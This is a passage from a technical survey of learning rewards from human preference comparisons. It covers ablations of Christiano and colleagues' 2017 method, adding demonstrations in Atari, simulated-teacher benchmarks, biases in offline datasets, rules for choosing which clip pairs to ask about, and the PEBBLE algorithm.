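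Later researchers kept reducing the number of labels. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered 400 questions to teach a simulated robot to open a window, and the robot started with a hand-written approximate reward. In *OPRIDE* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues report strong results on simulated robot-arm tasks from as few as ten comparisons, but their agents learn from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and don't have to explore for themselves.

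### Which parts of the method mattered

To find out, Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time, using scripted labels.

On the simulated robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips for the same number of labels. Longer clips give the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People need some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond that the time they need to judge it grows roughly in proportion to its length. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest clips for which judging time was roughly proportional to length, so that people spent little of it working out what they were seeing.

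In one test, the scripted teacher gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparing two clips, and the reward model learned to predict that total. An exact total contains more information than a comparison, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. This is probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which makes totals hard to predict, while a comparison only requires getting the order right. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better. The main argument for comparisons is that people find it hard to give consistent scores, but this test doesn't address it because the scripted teacher's scores were exact.

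*One reward model instead of several.* The standard method averaged three reward models and showed people the clips on which the three disagreed most. With only one model there is no disagreement to measure, so the program chose clips at random. Early experiments had suggested that averaging helped, but Christiano and colleagues single out no clear effect of removing it. (Choosing clips by disagreement made some tasks worse.)

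### Adding demonstrations

The 2017 method depends on the agent happening to do something worth preferring. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player needs a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. An agent that acts at random practically never completes the series, so all its clips look equally bad. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) noted in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that comparisons also supply little information, only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

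They dealt with both problems by starting from recordings of an expert game tester. Each game had three to nine recorded attempts, between about 12 and 84 minutes of play. They kept six of the earlier games, dropped Space Invaders because they had no recordings of it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are all hard to explore.

The agent first learned to imitate the tester. It then played, an annotator compared the first 500 pairs of clips, and the reward model learned from the answers. Next, the agent trained on the tester's recordings again, this time with predicted rewards attached. After that, the agent practised for 100,000 steps with a fixed reward model, and the reward model then learned from new labels. This cycle repeated 500 times, though with human annotators, new labels arrived only about every six hours, or every twelve cycles.

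The agent learned its policy with deep Q-learning from demonstrations, an off-policy algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. An extra term in the loss pushes the value of the tester's action above the alternatives by a fixed margin. The changing reward caused no trouble because the program didn't store rewards in the replay buffer, but recalculated them with the current reward model each time it drew on old experience.

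The full schedule had 6,800 labels, which would take about nine hours to provide at the rate Ibarz and colleagues assumed. They also tested schedules with 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. A scripted teacher provided the labels in most experiments, and contractors provided them in some. In most games, the contractors' labels worked about as well as the scripted teacher's.

### What the demonstrations added

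Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. With comparisons alone, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, however many labels they had. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations and the fewest labels outperformed agents with all 6,800 labels but no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single attempt, made a significant difference, and half worked about as well as all of them. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

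Imitation was fragile, however. At one point the program blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the recordings than in the agent's own view of the game. This mismatch reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons outperformed agents trained by imitation alone in eight of the nine games (the figure in the abstract is seven). The exception was Private Eye, where adding comparisons made the agent play much worse. Points are so rare in this game that many pairs of clips contain none, and the scripted teacher labels such pairs equal. The reward model then has little to learn from, and training on its predictions probably made the agent lose some of the good play it had copied.

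The remedy was to generate labels automatically. The program paired each clip from the first batch with a random clip from the tester's recordings and labeled the tester's clip as better. The 1,000 extra labels raised the Private Eye score to 52,000, more than the same algorithm achieved with the true reward. The method also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. It hurt performance in Breakout because the tester never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it.

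The table compares the tester's average score with the average scores of two agents that had the demonstrations. One agent learned from 6,800 scripted labels plus the automatic labels, and the other learned from the true reward.

| Game | Game tester | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
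| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues describe the agent's play in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, a level that pure imitation could not have reached. But the tester they compared it with was weak at both games. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so the tester's −8 means they usually lost to the game's built-in player. In Enduro, the agent did better without the recordings. The Breakout agent also beat the tester's average, but its scores varied widely between runs, and Ibarz and colleagues did not count it as superhuman.

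In most of the other games, the agent scored far below the tester. It did worst in Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air. The agent never learned to surface, because the penalty for the end of a game was small and staying down gave it more time to shoot. Comparisons also convey the size of a reward poorly. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100, so the reward model can only learn the difference from other pairs with values in between. In Seaquest, bringing rescued divers to the surface earns far more than shooting enemies, and the learned reward did not reflect this.

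The labels account for only part of the agent's shortfall. Ibarz and colleagues also ran their algorithm without demonstrations, using 6,800 scripted labels, and compared the scores with those from 2017, which used 5,500 labels. Scores rose from 20 to 100 in Breakout and from 0 to 1,600 in Enduro, but fell from 10,000 to 3,000 in Beamrider and from 13,000 to 5,800 in Qbert. The number of labels was similar, so most of these changes probably come from the reinforcement learning algorithm. Halving the labels raised the Qbert score to 7,800, so modest score differences between label counts in these experiments may be noise.

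## Benchmark tasks and simulated teachers

A scripted teacher supplied the labels in most of the Atari and robot experiments so far. Researchers still test most new methods this way, on a small set of standard simulated tasks.

| Test bed | Typical tasks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Pong, Breakout, Enduro | Points in the game |
| MuJoCo locomotion | Make a one-legged, two-legged or "cheetah" robot run | Total reward, mostly for forward speed |
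| DeepMind Control Suite | Make a two-legged or four-legged robot walk | Total reward |
| Meta-World | Use a robot arm to press a button, open a drawer or insert a peg | Percentage of attempts that reach the goal |
| D4RL | Learn running, mazes or kitchen tasks from recordings only | Score of the finished policy in the simulator |

No set total reward counts as success, so researchers usually compare a method's total with that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. If that agent is weak, the method can look better than it is.

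Meta-World has a clearer criterion for success, such as whether the arm presses the button. But the scripted teacher usually bases its judgements on a separate reward that gives credit for partial progress, so an agent can receive steadily better judgements without completing any more tasks.

In D4RL, the agent has to learn a policy from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, without practising. Each running robot has five collections, which record the behaviour of: a policy that acts at random, a half-trained policy ("medium"), the whole course of training up to that level ("medium-replay"), an expert, and a mixture of half-trained and expert policies.

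### Why a program usually answers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give two reasons in *B-Pref* for simulating the teacher. Researchers can measure exactly how well the agent did against a programmed reward function, but they can't look up a person's. A program also answers instantly. On the robot-arm tasks, Lee and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 labels per run and repeated each experiment ten times. At three to five seconds per comparison, the pace of the contractors in the 2017 experiments, a person would need 17 to 28 hours to provide 20,000 labels.

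The drawback is that the standard scripted teacher is never wrong. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) object in *Uni-RLHF* that experiments with such teachers assume an endless supply of unbiased expert answers, which is rare in practice.

### B-Pref's imperfect teachers

Lee and colleagues kept the scripted teacher but gave it faults. Given clips A and B, their program follows four steps:

1. If the true reward in both clips totals less than a threshold, it skips the pair.
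2. If the two totals are closer together than a threshold, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(S(A) − S(B)))).
4. It then reverses its choice with probability ε.

S is a weighted total of the k true rewards in a clip:

S = rₖ + γrₖ₋₁ + γ²rₖ₋₂ + …

This is the Bradley-Terry model with two extra settings. The first, β, controls how reliably the program picks the clip with the higher total. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the higher total. The second, γ, discounts backwards from the end of the clip. If γ is below 1, the last steps count most, as they might for a person who remembers the end best.

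The benchmark compares a perfect teacher with five others, each of which has a single fault:

- The noisy teacher has β = 1. It picks the wrong clip about 5% of the time when the totals differ by 3, and nearly half the time when they differ by 0.1.
- The mistaken teacher reverses 10% of its answers, however obvious the right one is.
- The skipping teacher gives no answer when both clips are poor. Its threshold is a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip, so it rises as the agent improves.
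- The tying teacher uses the same threshold for the difference between the clips. If the agent averages 20 points per clip, two clips within 2 points of each other are a tie.
- The short-sighted teacher has γ = 0.9. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight and the first step almost none.

The amount of noise at β = 1 depends on how large a task's rewards are. Lee and colleagues scaled the two thresholds to each task but used the same β for every task, so the noisy teacher may be much less reliable in one task than in another.

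They used two walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and two arm tasks from Meta-World. For walking, the main measure is the normalised return:

normalised return = average return with learned reward / average return with true reward

For the arm, the metric is the success rate. To limit the influence of lucky and unlucky runs, they report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the ten runs. They also vary the number of labels to see how efficiently a method uses them.

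Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE, the off-policy method, and PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 on-policy method. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, especially those with the arm. Both methods often performed poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers, which give wrong labels, but worked fairly well with skips and ties. On the four-legged robot, these responses even led to better results than a perfect teacher's labels. This is probably because a perfect teacher always names a winner, even when the difference is trivial, so the reward model learns to separate clips that are almost equally good. Lee and colleagues do not identify a clear effect of short-sightedness.

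The 2017 method allows for 10% of answers being random, but half of those would be right by luck, so the mistaken teacher is harsher than the method assumes. Lee and colleagues tried a similar allowance by training the reward model towards probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. This barely helped with 500 labels from the mistaken teacher on the two-legged robot.

With a perfect teacher, the 2017 practice of asking more questions early in training was not much better than asking at a steady rate on most tasks, and neither was asking more questions later.

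All these faults are errors in reporting one known reward. None of the simulated teachers accounts for qualities the reward leaves out, such as a natural gait, and none simulates fatigue or changing preferences. Kim and colleagues found that people considered a robot's direction while the scripted teacher did not, and adding more random errors would not reproduce such disagreements. The tasks are also relatively easy to learn from because the agent receives exact joint readings instead of camera images, and the true reward gives credit at every step.

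### Episode endings that reveal the goal

A benchmark can also give the agent information that the preference labels don't contain. In the standard version of the one-legged robot task, an attempt ends when the robot falls. Suppose the reward model has learned nothing and predicts a reward of 1 for every step. A robot that falls after 50 steps receives a total reward of 50, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps receives 1,000. The agent will learn to keep its balance, and this improvement will seem to come from the preference-learning method.

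Besides removing these endings from the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues hid lost lives and the end of each game from the Atari agent, so that it experienced one continuous game. In every game except Pong, the scripted teacher's reward included a penalty when the game ended, which the agent could learn about only through comparisons. They also blacked out the scores, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Tasks with the standard endings are easier, so results on them aren't directly comparable with theirs.

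### Offline datasets that hardly need a reward

Recorded data can reveal even more about the task. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested this by replacing every reward in a D4RL dataset with either zero or the dataset's average reward, so that the rewards contained no information about the task. They then trained agents as usual. The table gives some of their results, averaged over three runs. Scores are comparable only within a row.

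| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-legged robot, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

In the first three rows, an agent with no useful reward does about as well as one with the true reward, so high scores for learned rewards can be misleading. On the "medium" cheetah data, rewards learned from comparisons scored between 94 and 103, depending on how the program chose the clips, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward gives 100. The constant average reward scores 97 on the same scale.

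Shin and colleagues explain that many offline algorithms resemble imitation. They prove that advantage-weighted regression, the algorithm used in these experiments, becomes behavioural cloning when every reward is zero. Copying the recordings is enough if they show an expert, but the maze recordings show an agent travelling between random points, so copying them doesn't take an agent to any particular goal.

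To find datasets that do test reward learning, they measured how much performance depended on the reward:

degradation = (true − best uninformed) / (true − worst uninformed)

Here "true" is the score with the true reward, and the uninformed scores are those in the last three columns. The result is 87% for the small maze and 2.5% for the medium cheetah data. Only five of the 17 datasets reached the 20% threshold.

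They also designed tasks that the recordings never show in full. In one, a cart has to balance a pole, and the only recordings come from a controller acting at random. The pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps in the recordings, and for 111 steps after preference learning. Copying the recordings alone could not explain such a large improvement.

### The survival instinct

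In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true reward with zero, random values or its negative, which penalises the agent for doing well. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. On several D4RL datasets the agents still did well, and some outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

Imitation can't explain this, because the agents often did much better than the behaviour in the recordings. Li and colleagues attribute the effect to pessimism in the algorithms combined with a bias in the data. An offline agent can't test actions that the recordings don't cover, so most offline algorithms assume that unfamiliar situations are bad. This gives the agent an incentive to stay within the recorded data for as long as possible, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. The data are biased because a recording stops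 when the robot falls, so the longest recordings tend to show the best behaviour.

The simplest example is a grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recordings stop when the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to any path that leads to the end of the recorded data, whatever the rewards along the way. Only the path to the key avoids this penalty, so the agent learns to reach the key with all three wrong rewards, while an agent that copies the recordings fails.

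Both causes have to be present. All the cheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. They also did worse than agents with the true reward on the "medium-replay" data for the one-legged and two-legged robots, where the varied recordings show many ways to survive. The algorithm also matters. Conservative Q-learning, a popular offline method, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the two-legged robot.

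Li and colleagues recommend training agents on wrong rewards as a routine control. They propose a score for the bias in a dataset:

bias = best possible return / (best possible return − worst return with a wrong reward)

If the best possible return is 100, the bias is 5 when the worst of the three wrong rewards yields 80, and 1.25 when it yields 20. The higher the bias, the less a good result shows about the quality of a learned reward.

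Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that most offline preference methods had been tested on D4RL. They built a new dataset from Meta-World and DeepMind Control Suite tasks so that a policy could not succeed on the survival instinct alone. Existing methods failed to learn many of these tasks properly, even with large numbers of labels.

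However, Meta-World datasets can have the same problem. Li and colleagues collected their own Meta-World recordings for 15 tasks, cutting off failed attempts after 500 steps and treating successful ones as if they continued forever. With wrong rewards, two of their algorithms generally did as well as imitation or better. Whether a dataset tests reward learning therefore depends on how researchers collected the recordings, and they can check this directly by running the wrong-reward control.

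### Real labels and personal preferences

Most benchmarks still rely on a programmed score, though in the BASALT contest people judge the finished behaviour. Two newer benchmarks measure things that B-Pref and earlier benchmarks could not.

Uni-RLHF replaces the scripted teacher with crowd workers. Yuan and colleagues built a labelling website and used it to collect 30 datasets of human feedback covering about 15 million steps of recorded behaviour. They filtered the answers twice to remove unreliable ones. Anyone can reuse the labels, so two algorithms can learn from exactly the same human answers, which is difficult when each team hires its own judges. (A later section covers what these labels show about real people.)

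The website accepts five kinds of feedback, and stores each in a standard format:

- comparisons of two clips
- comparisons on separate attributes, such as a robot's speed and posture
- ratings, such as good, average or bad
- boxes around the important objects in an image
- marks at the important moments, such as picking up a key

For the boxes, a program first outlines every object and the person removes the irrelevant ones, which is quicker than drawing them.

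Many of the supported tasks come from D4RL, so using human labels doesn't remove the problem that Shin, Li and their colleagues found. If a constant reward works well on a dataset, an agent could succeed there even with careless labels.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a robot arm does a job the way a particular person likes. Its 312 tasks are based on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks, and each combines a job with zero or more preferences. Some of the 37 preferences concern movement, such as keeping away from the stove, and others concern technique, such as picking up a mug by its handle. The rest describe the user and affect which object the arm should choose. For example, somebody who likes to protect the table would want the mug on a coaster.

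Older manipulation benchmarks record only whether the arm completed the task. LIBERO-PeRM also grades how well each attempt met the preference, as 0, ¼, ¾ or 1. The satisfaction score is the average grade, with failed attempts counting as 0. Depending on the preference, a program measures the arm's path, checks which objects the arm moved, or has a vision-language model inspect images of the attempt.

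Li and colleagues tested six vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The strongest, π0.5, completed 97.5% of the jobs with a movement preference but scored only 24.4% for satisfaction. On jobs with a technique preference, its success rate was 100% and its satisfaction score was 25%. Both satisfaction scores are a quarter of the success rate, as they would be if every completed job had been graded ¼. The model probably did the jobs in its usual way and ignored the preferences, which the success rate alone would not have shown. When the user's preference affected the choice of object, success fell to 19%.

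After further training on demonstrations of the preferred behaviour, π0.5 reached 85% success and 82% satisfaction across all three kinds of preference. These fell to 37% and 28% when the jobs and preferences were the same but the layout was unfamiliar. Satisfaction was only 43% when the instruction included the preference in its wording or implied it, for example through a remark that the mug had just come out of the microwave.

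LIBERO-PeRM doesn't yet test learning from comparisons, because its models learn from demonstrations and get the preference as written text. It also covers only preferences that can be put into words and checked automatically, which leaves out many cases where comparing clips would be most useful.

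## Choosing which clips a person compares

An Atari agent that trains for 50 million steps produces 2 million clips of 25 steps, which could form about 2 trillion pairs. A person compares a few thousand of them. Some pairs would improve the reward model a lot and others not at all, so choosing well could greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing pairs (papers call this query selection), but picking them at random has often worked about as well.

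### The ideal question

Ideally, the program would ask the question whose answer would improve the agent most. The average improvement is the *expected value of information*. To calculate it for one pair of clips, the program would have to:

1. suppose that the person prefers clip A, refit the reward model to that answer and retrain the policy on the new rewards
2. do the same for clip B
3. estimate how much better each new policy is than the current one, and average the two gains according to how likely each answer is.

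In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues call this intractable because it means averaging over everything the retrained policy might do. By a rough calculation, it would take 300 years of training for Atari. Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidate pairs for every pair they showed to a person, so 5,500 labels involve 55,000 candidates and 110,000 retrained policies, and training one policy took them about a day. Continuing from the current policy each time would be faster than starting again, but nobody has the true reward needed to measure the gain.

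In 2012, *APRIL* estimated how useful each answer would be, but its reward was a weighted sum of a few features. With neural networks, researchers use simpler rules to choose comparisons whose answers are likely to change the reward model, and hope that a better reward model leads to a better agent.

### Five simpler rules

*Uniform sampling* picks pairs at random. It costs almost nothing to compute, so any other rule has to beat it to be worth using.

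*Disagreement sampling* needs several reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the labels. Each model predicts the probability that the person will prefer the first clip in a pair, and the program picks the pairs for which these predictions have the highest variance. The models should agree on pairs where the existing labels already make the answer clear.

*Entropy sampling* picks the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to a coin toss. If p is the probability that the person prefers clip A, the entropy in bits is

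H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.47 bits at 0.9 or 0.1.

*Volume removal* comes from Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their program keeps a probability for every possible reward function. When the person answers, it multiplies each probability by the chance that the answer would have been given under that reward function. A reward function that made the answer unlikely loses most of its probability. The "volume removed" is the total probability lost, and the program asks the question with the largest expected loss. With two clips, the expected loss is

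1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²

where p̄ is the predicted probability averaged over all the reward functions. The program also designs its own trajectories to show, instead of picking from recorded ones. In a simulated driving task, it found the desired reward faster than methods that lacked either feature.

However, in *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in volume removal. If the two clips are identical, every reward function gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so either answer halves the probability of every reward function. This removes half the total, the most that a two-clip question can remove, but the program learns nothing because the reward functions keep the same probabilities relative to each other. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on some other question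 first.

They recommend *information gain* instead:

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p)

The first term is how uncertain the program is about the person's answer. The second is how uncertain the person would be, averaged over the reward functions she might have. The rule therefore favours questions whose answers the program can't predict but the person can give confidently.

### A worked example

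Suppose there are three reward models, all equally likely to be right, and two pairs of clips of the arm folding a cloth. In the first pair, one clip shows a neat but slow fold and the other a quick, crooked one. The models put the probability that a person prefers the neat fold at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. In both clips of the second pair, the arm barely touches the cloth, and all three models give each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred.

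| Rule | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disagreement (variance) | 0.107 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0.35 bits | 0 bits |

The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so entropy and volume removal give both the same score. Averaging the three models' separate entropies would be worse, because it gives 0.65 bits for the first pair and 1 bit for the second, which ranks the second pair higher. Information gain subtracts this average from the entropy of the average prediction, which is 1 bit for both pairs. The result is 0.35 bits for the first pair and 0 for the second.

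If the person prefers the neat fold, the probabilities of the three models change from a third each to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. Any answer about the second pair would leave them unchanged.

### Questions that are too hard to answer

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that needs to know how fast to reach for a plate. The user is equally likely to want any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal splits the range in half by having the user choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, but nobody can see that difference. A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second splits the range at the same point, and most people could answer it.

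*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares the two rules using simulated users, whose true rewards are known, so the researchers could count wrong answers. Information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions, and to faster learning. Real people also answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in simulated driving, a simulated tossing task and a task with a physical Fetch robot. A real person's true reward is unknown, so the evidence from people is mainly what they say about the questions. In the 2019 work, Bıyık and colleagues report that users found the questions chosen by information gain easier.

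The rule can also determine when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example for the time it takes to answer, and stop once every question's penalty exceeds its gain. Someone still has to set the penalty, for example by deciding how many bits of information justify a minute of the user's time.

Information gain avoids hard questions only if the program correctly predicts what the person will find hard. The program predicts this from the difference between the clips' total rewards, but a person also has to see the difference. Suppose that, in the first pair above, the models disagree about a joint angle that is barely visible in the video. The calculation still gives 0.35 bits, but the person is guessing, so her answer carries no information. The program will treat her answer as evidence anyway and favour one of the models.

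*DAPPER* (2025) deals with this by training a separate network to predict whether a person can tell two policies apart. Each question compares the newest policy with an older one, and the program is more likely to pick an older policy that the network predicts will look different from the newest. Training also rewards the newest policy for being distinguishable from older ones.

### Mixed results with neural networks

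The rewards in the driving and household examples have only a few unknown weights, so a program can track which values are still plausible. A deep reward model has too many weights for that, and an ensemble of three networks is a rough substitute.

Christiano and colleagues call their disagreement rule "a crude approximation", and on some tasks it did worse than random choice. Ibarz and colleagues also found that choosing by disagreement was no better than random choice in Atari. Because it also slowed updates to the reward model, they chose clips at random.

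Lee and colleagues had more success in PEBBLE. On the four-legged walking task, both disagreement and entropy beat random choice over ten runs. On the simpler two-legged and cheetah tasks, neither improved on random choice. Wilson and colleagues had found a similar split in 2012, when well-chosen questions saved many labels on mountain car but few on acrobot.

### Asking about what the agent does now

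*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that the chosen clips are often out of date. PEBBLE trains its agent off-policy and picks clips from stored experience, much of which shows behaviour the agent has since abandoned. If the arm has stopped knocking the cloth off the table, comparing two ways of knocking it off may improve the reward model overall without helping the arm learn to fold.

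One experiment used eight labels in total to train a policy to move a dot across a square to a goal. Choosing clips at random or by disagreement mostly picked ones from places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing recent clips led to much better performance.

Their remedy is to choose clips at random from only the latest trajectories. In most tasks, they reduced the pool from 100 trajectories to 10. Adding this change to PEBBLE considerably improved the results on three running and walking tasks. Taking even 20% of the questions from the whole stored history made their full method worse.

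Hu and colleagues support the idea with a bound on the error in the agent's value estimates:

error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy produces, and α is the error in learning the value function. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100ε + α. It doesn't include the reward model's errors on other states and actions. But the bound only covers how well the agent can evaluate its current policy. To find a better policy, the agent also needs accurate rewards for actions that it rarely takes.

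Outdated clips can't explain all the disappointing results. On-policy methods don't have this problem, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, and the 2017 experiments were on-policy. Ibarz and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm, but after the first batch they drew clips from the agent's new play in each cycle. Choosing clips by disagreement gave no reliable benefit in either case, so poor estimates of uncertainty are probably also part of the explanation.

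In offline learning, the agent produces no new behaviour during training. Yang and colleagues criticise disagreement sampling in this setting as an inefficient way to find the best policy. Two reward models can score a clip very differently even when neither would lead the agent to imitate it.

### The risk of asking too narrowly

Clips in a very small pool tend to look alike because they come from only a handful of recent attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest this is why shrinking the pool to five trajectories didn't always help.

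In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) present PoLiCER, which selects clips by how likely the current policy would be to produce them, instead of by age. An old clip can therefore still qualify if the agent would behave the same way today. But they warn that comparing only clips that reflect current behaviour gives overly local guidance. The reward model overfits to the early labels, and the agent then overestimates how good its actions are.

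Suppose all the early clips show a robot arm learning to grip a cloth. A reward model that fits the labels on those clips too closely may predict high rewards for any firm grip, including one that crumples the cloth. The value function learns from these predictions, and because the policy is trained to choose actions with the highest estimated value, it tends to choose actions whose value is overestimated.

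PoLiCER resets the reward model and the value function that depends on it, using the value estimates to decide when. A reset discards what the network has learned, so it can be retrained without the bias it picked up from the first few labels. Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks.

In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the agent deliberately explores behaviour close to its current policy that it has rarely tried, and the questions mix familiar and unfamiliar clips. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that a wider choice of clips hurts, because they widened the choice with old behaviour, while this method adds new behaviour that the agent might soon adopt.

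### How many labels this saves

Hu and colleagues compared their full method, QPA, with a version of PEBBLE that chooses clips by disagreement. They averaged the scores over five runs with a scripted teacher.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 60 | 301 | 529 | 812 |
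| | 140 | 499 | 648 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

On the first two tasks, QPA with 60 labels did better than PEBBLE did with more than twice as many. On the four-legged robot, QPA with 600 labels did about as well as PEBBLE with 1,000. On the humanoid, both methods nearly failed with 5,000 labels. On three robot-arm tasks, QPA's success rate was five to seven percentage points higher than PEBBLE's with the same number of labels, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

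These savings come only partly from the choice of clips. QPA also trains the value function more often on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter pairs. SURF also gets extra training data out of each label, but it still chooses clips by disagreement. With 60 labels, it scored 544 on the two-legged walking task, almost as good as PEBBLE with 150. Much of the saving on that task may therefore be possible without changing which clips people see.

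Hu and colleagues also ran a small test on the cheetah with 100 labels from two people. QPA again learned more from them than PEBBLE did. The judges could skip pairs they found too hard, and skipped pairs didn't count towards the 100, so the total understates how many pairs they watched.

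## Getting more learning from each comparison

QPA needed fewer labels partly because it learned more from each one, and several other methods rely mainly on this approach. They reuse old experience, learn from unlabeled clips, or transfer what a reward model learned on other tasks. Most of them build on PEBBLE (2021).

### PEBBLE step by step

Lee and colleagues begin without any labels. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike the ones in its replay buffer:

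exploration reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest stored state)

If a robot arm hovers in one place, the distances between its stored states shrink and the reward falls. The arm gets more reward by moving somewhere new or pushing the cloth. This makes the first questions more useful, because an agent that has learned to move in varied ways produces clips that differ visibly.

The method then repeats four steps:

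1. The program shows the teacher a batch of pairs and stores the answers.
2. It updates three reward models using all the answers so far.
3. It recalculates the reward for every step in the replay buffer, including those from the exploration phase.
4. The agent keeps acting and learns from random samples of the buffer. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with a bonus for keeping actions varied.

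Without the third step, the agent would learn from stale rewards. SAC trains its value function by moving the estimate for each state and action towards

r + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

Suppose an early reward model gave 0.8 for raising the gripper and the current one gives 0.1. If the buffer holds 9,000 such steps with the old reward and 1,000 with the new one, the agent learns from an average reward of 0.73, so it keeps raising the gripper although the labels no longer support this. The error also spreads to earlier states, because their value estimates depend on those of later states. Recalculating the stored rewards with the current model fixes this and takes none of the teacher's time.

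### What PEBBLE achieved

Lee and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with a scripted teacher. On three walking and running tasks, they gave PEBBLE 400, 700 or 1,400 labels. They gave 1,400 or 2,100 to PrefPPO, the updated 2017 method, which learns with proximal policy optimization (PPO). With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. PrefPPO did worse than PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. These comparisons are fairer than comparing the two methods' scores directly, because SAC, which PEBBLE uses, usually needs less practice than PPO.

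PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks, but these took far more labels. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) gives a figure of 25,000 labels for opening a drawer.

An ablation on the four-legged walking task showed that recalculating the stored rewards helped a lot and exploring first helped further. The benefit of exploration depends on the task. Hejna and Sadigh left it out of their experiments because it made little difference with robot arms. They suggest a walking robot can quickly explore much of what matters, while an arm has to reach an object and then do something with it.

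Lee and colleagues also taught some behaviours themselves, judging one-second clips for at most an hour. They used 50 labels to teach a cart to swing a pole, 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg, and 50 to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, which had taken 900 labels in 2017.

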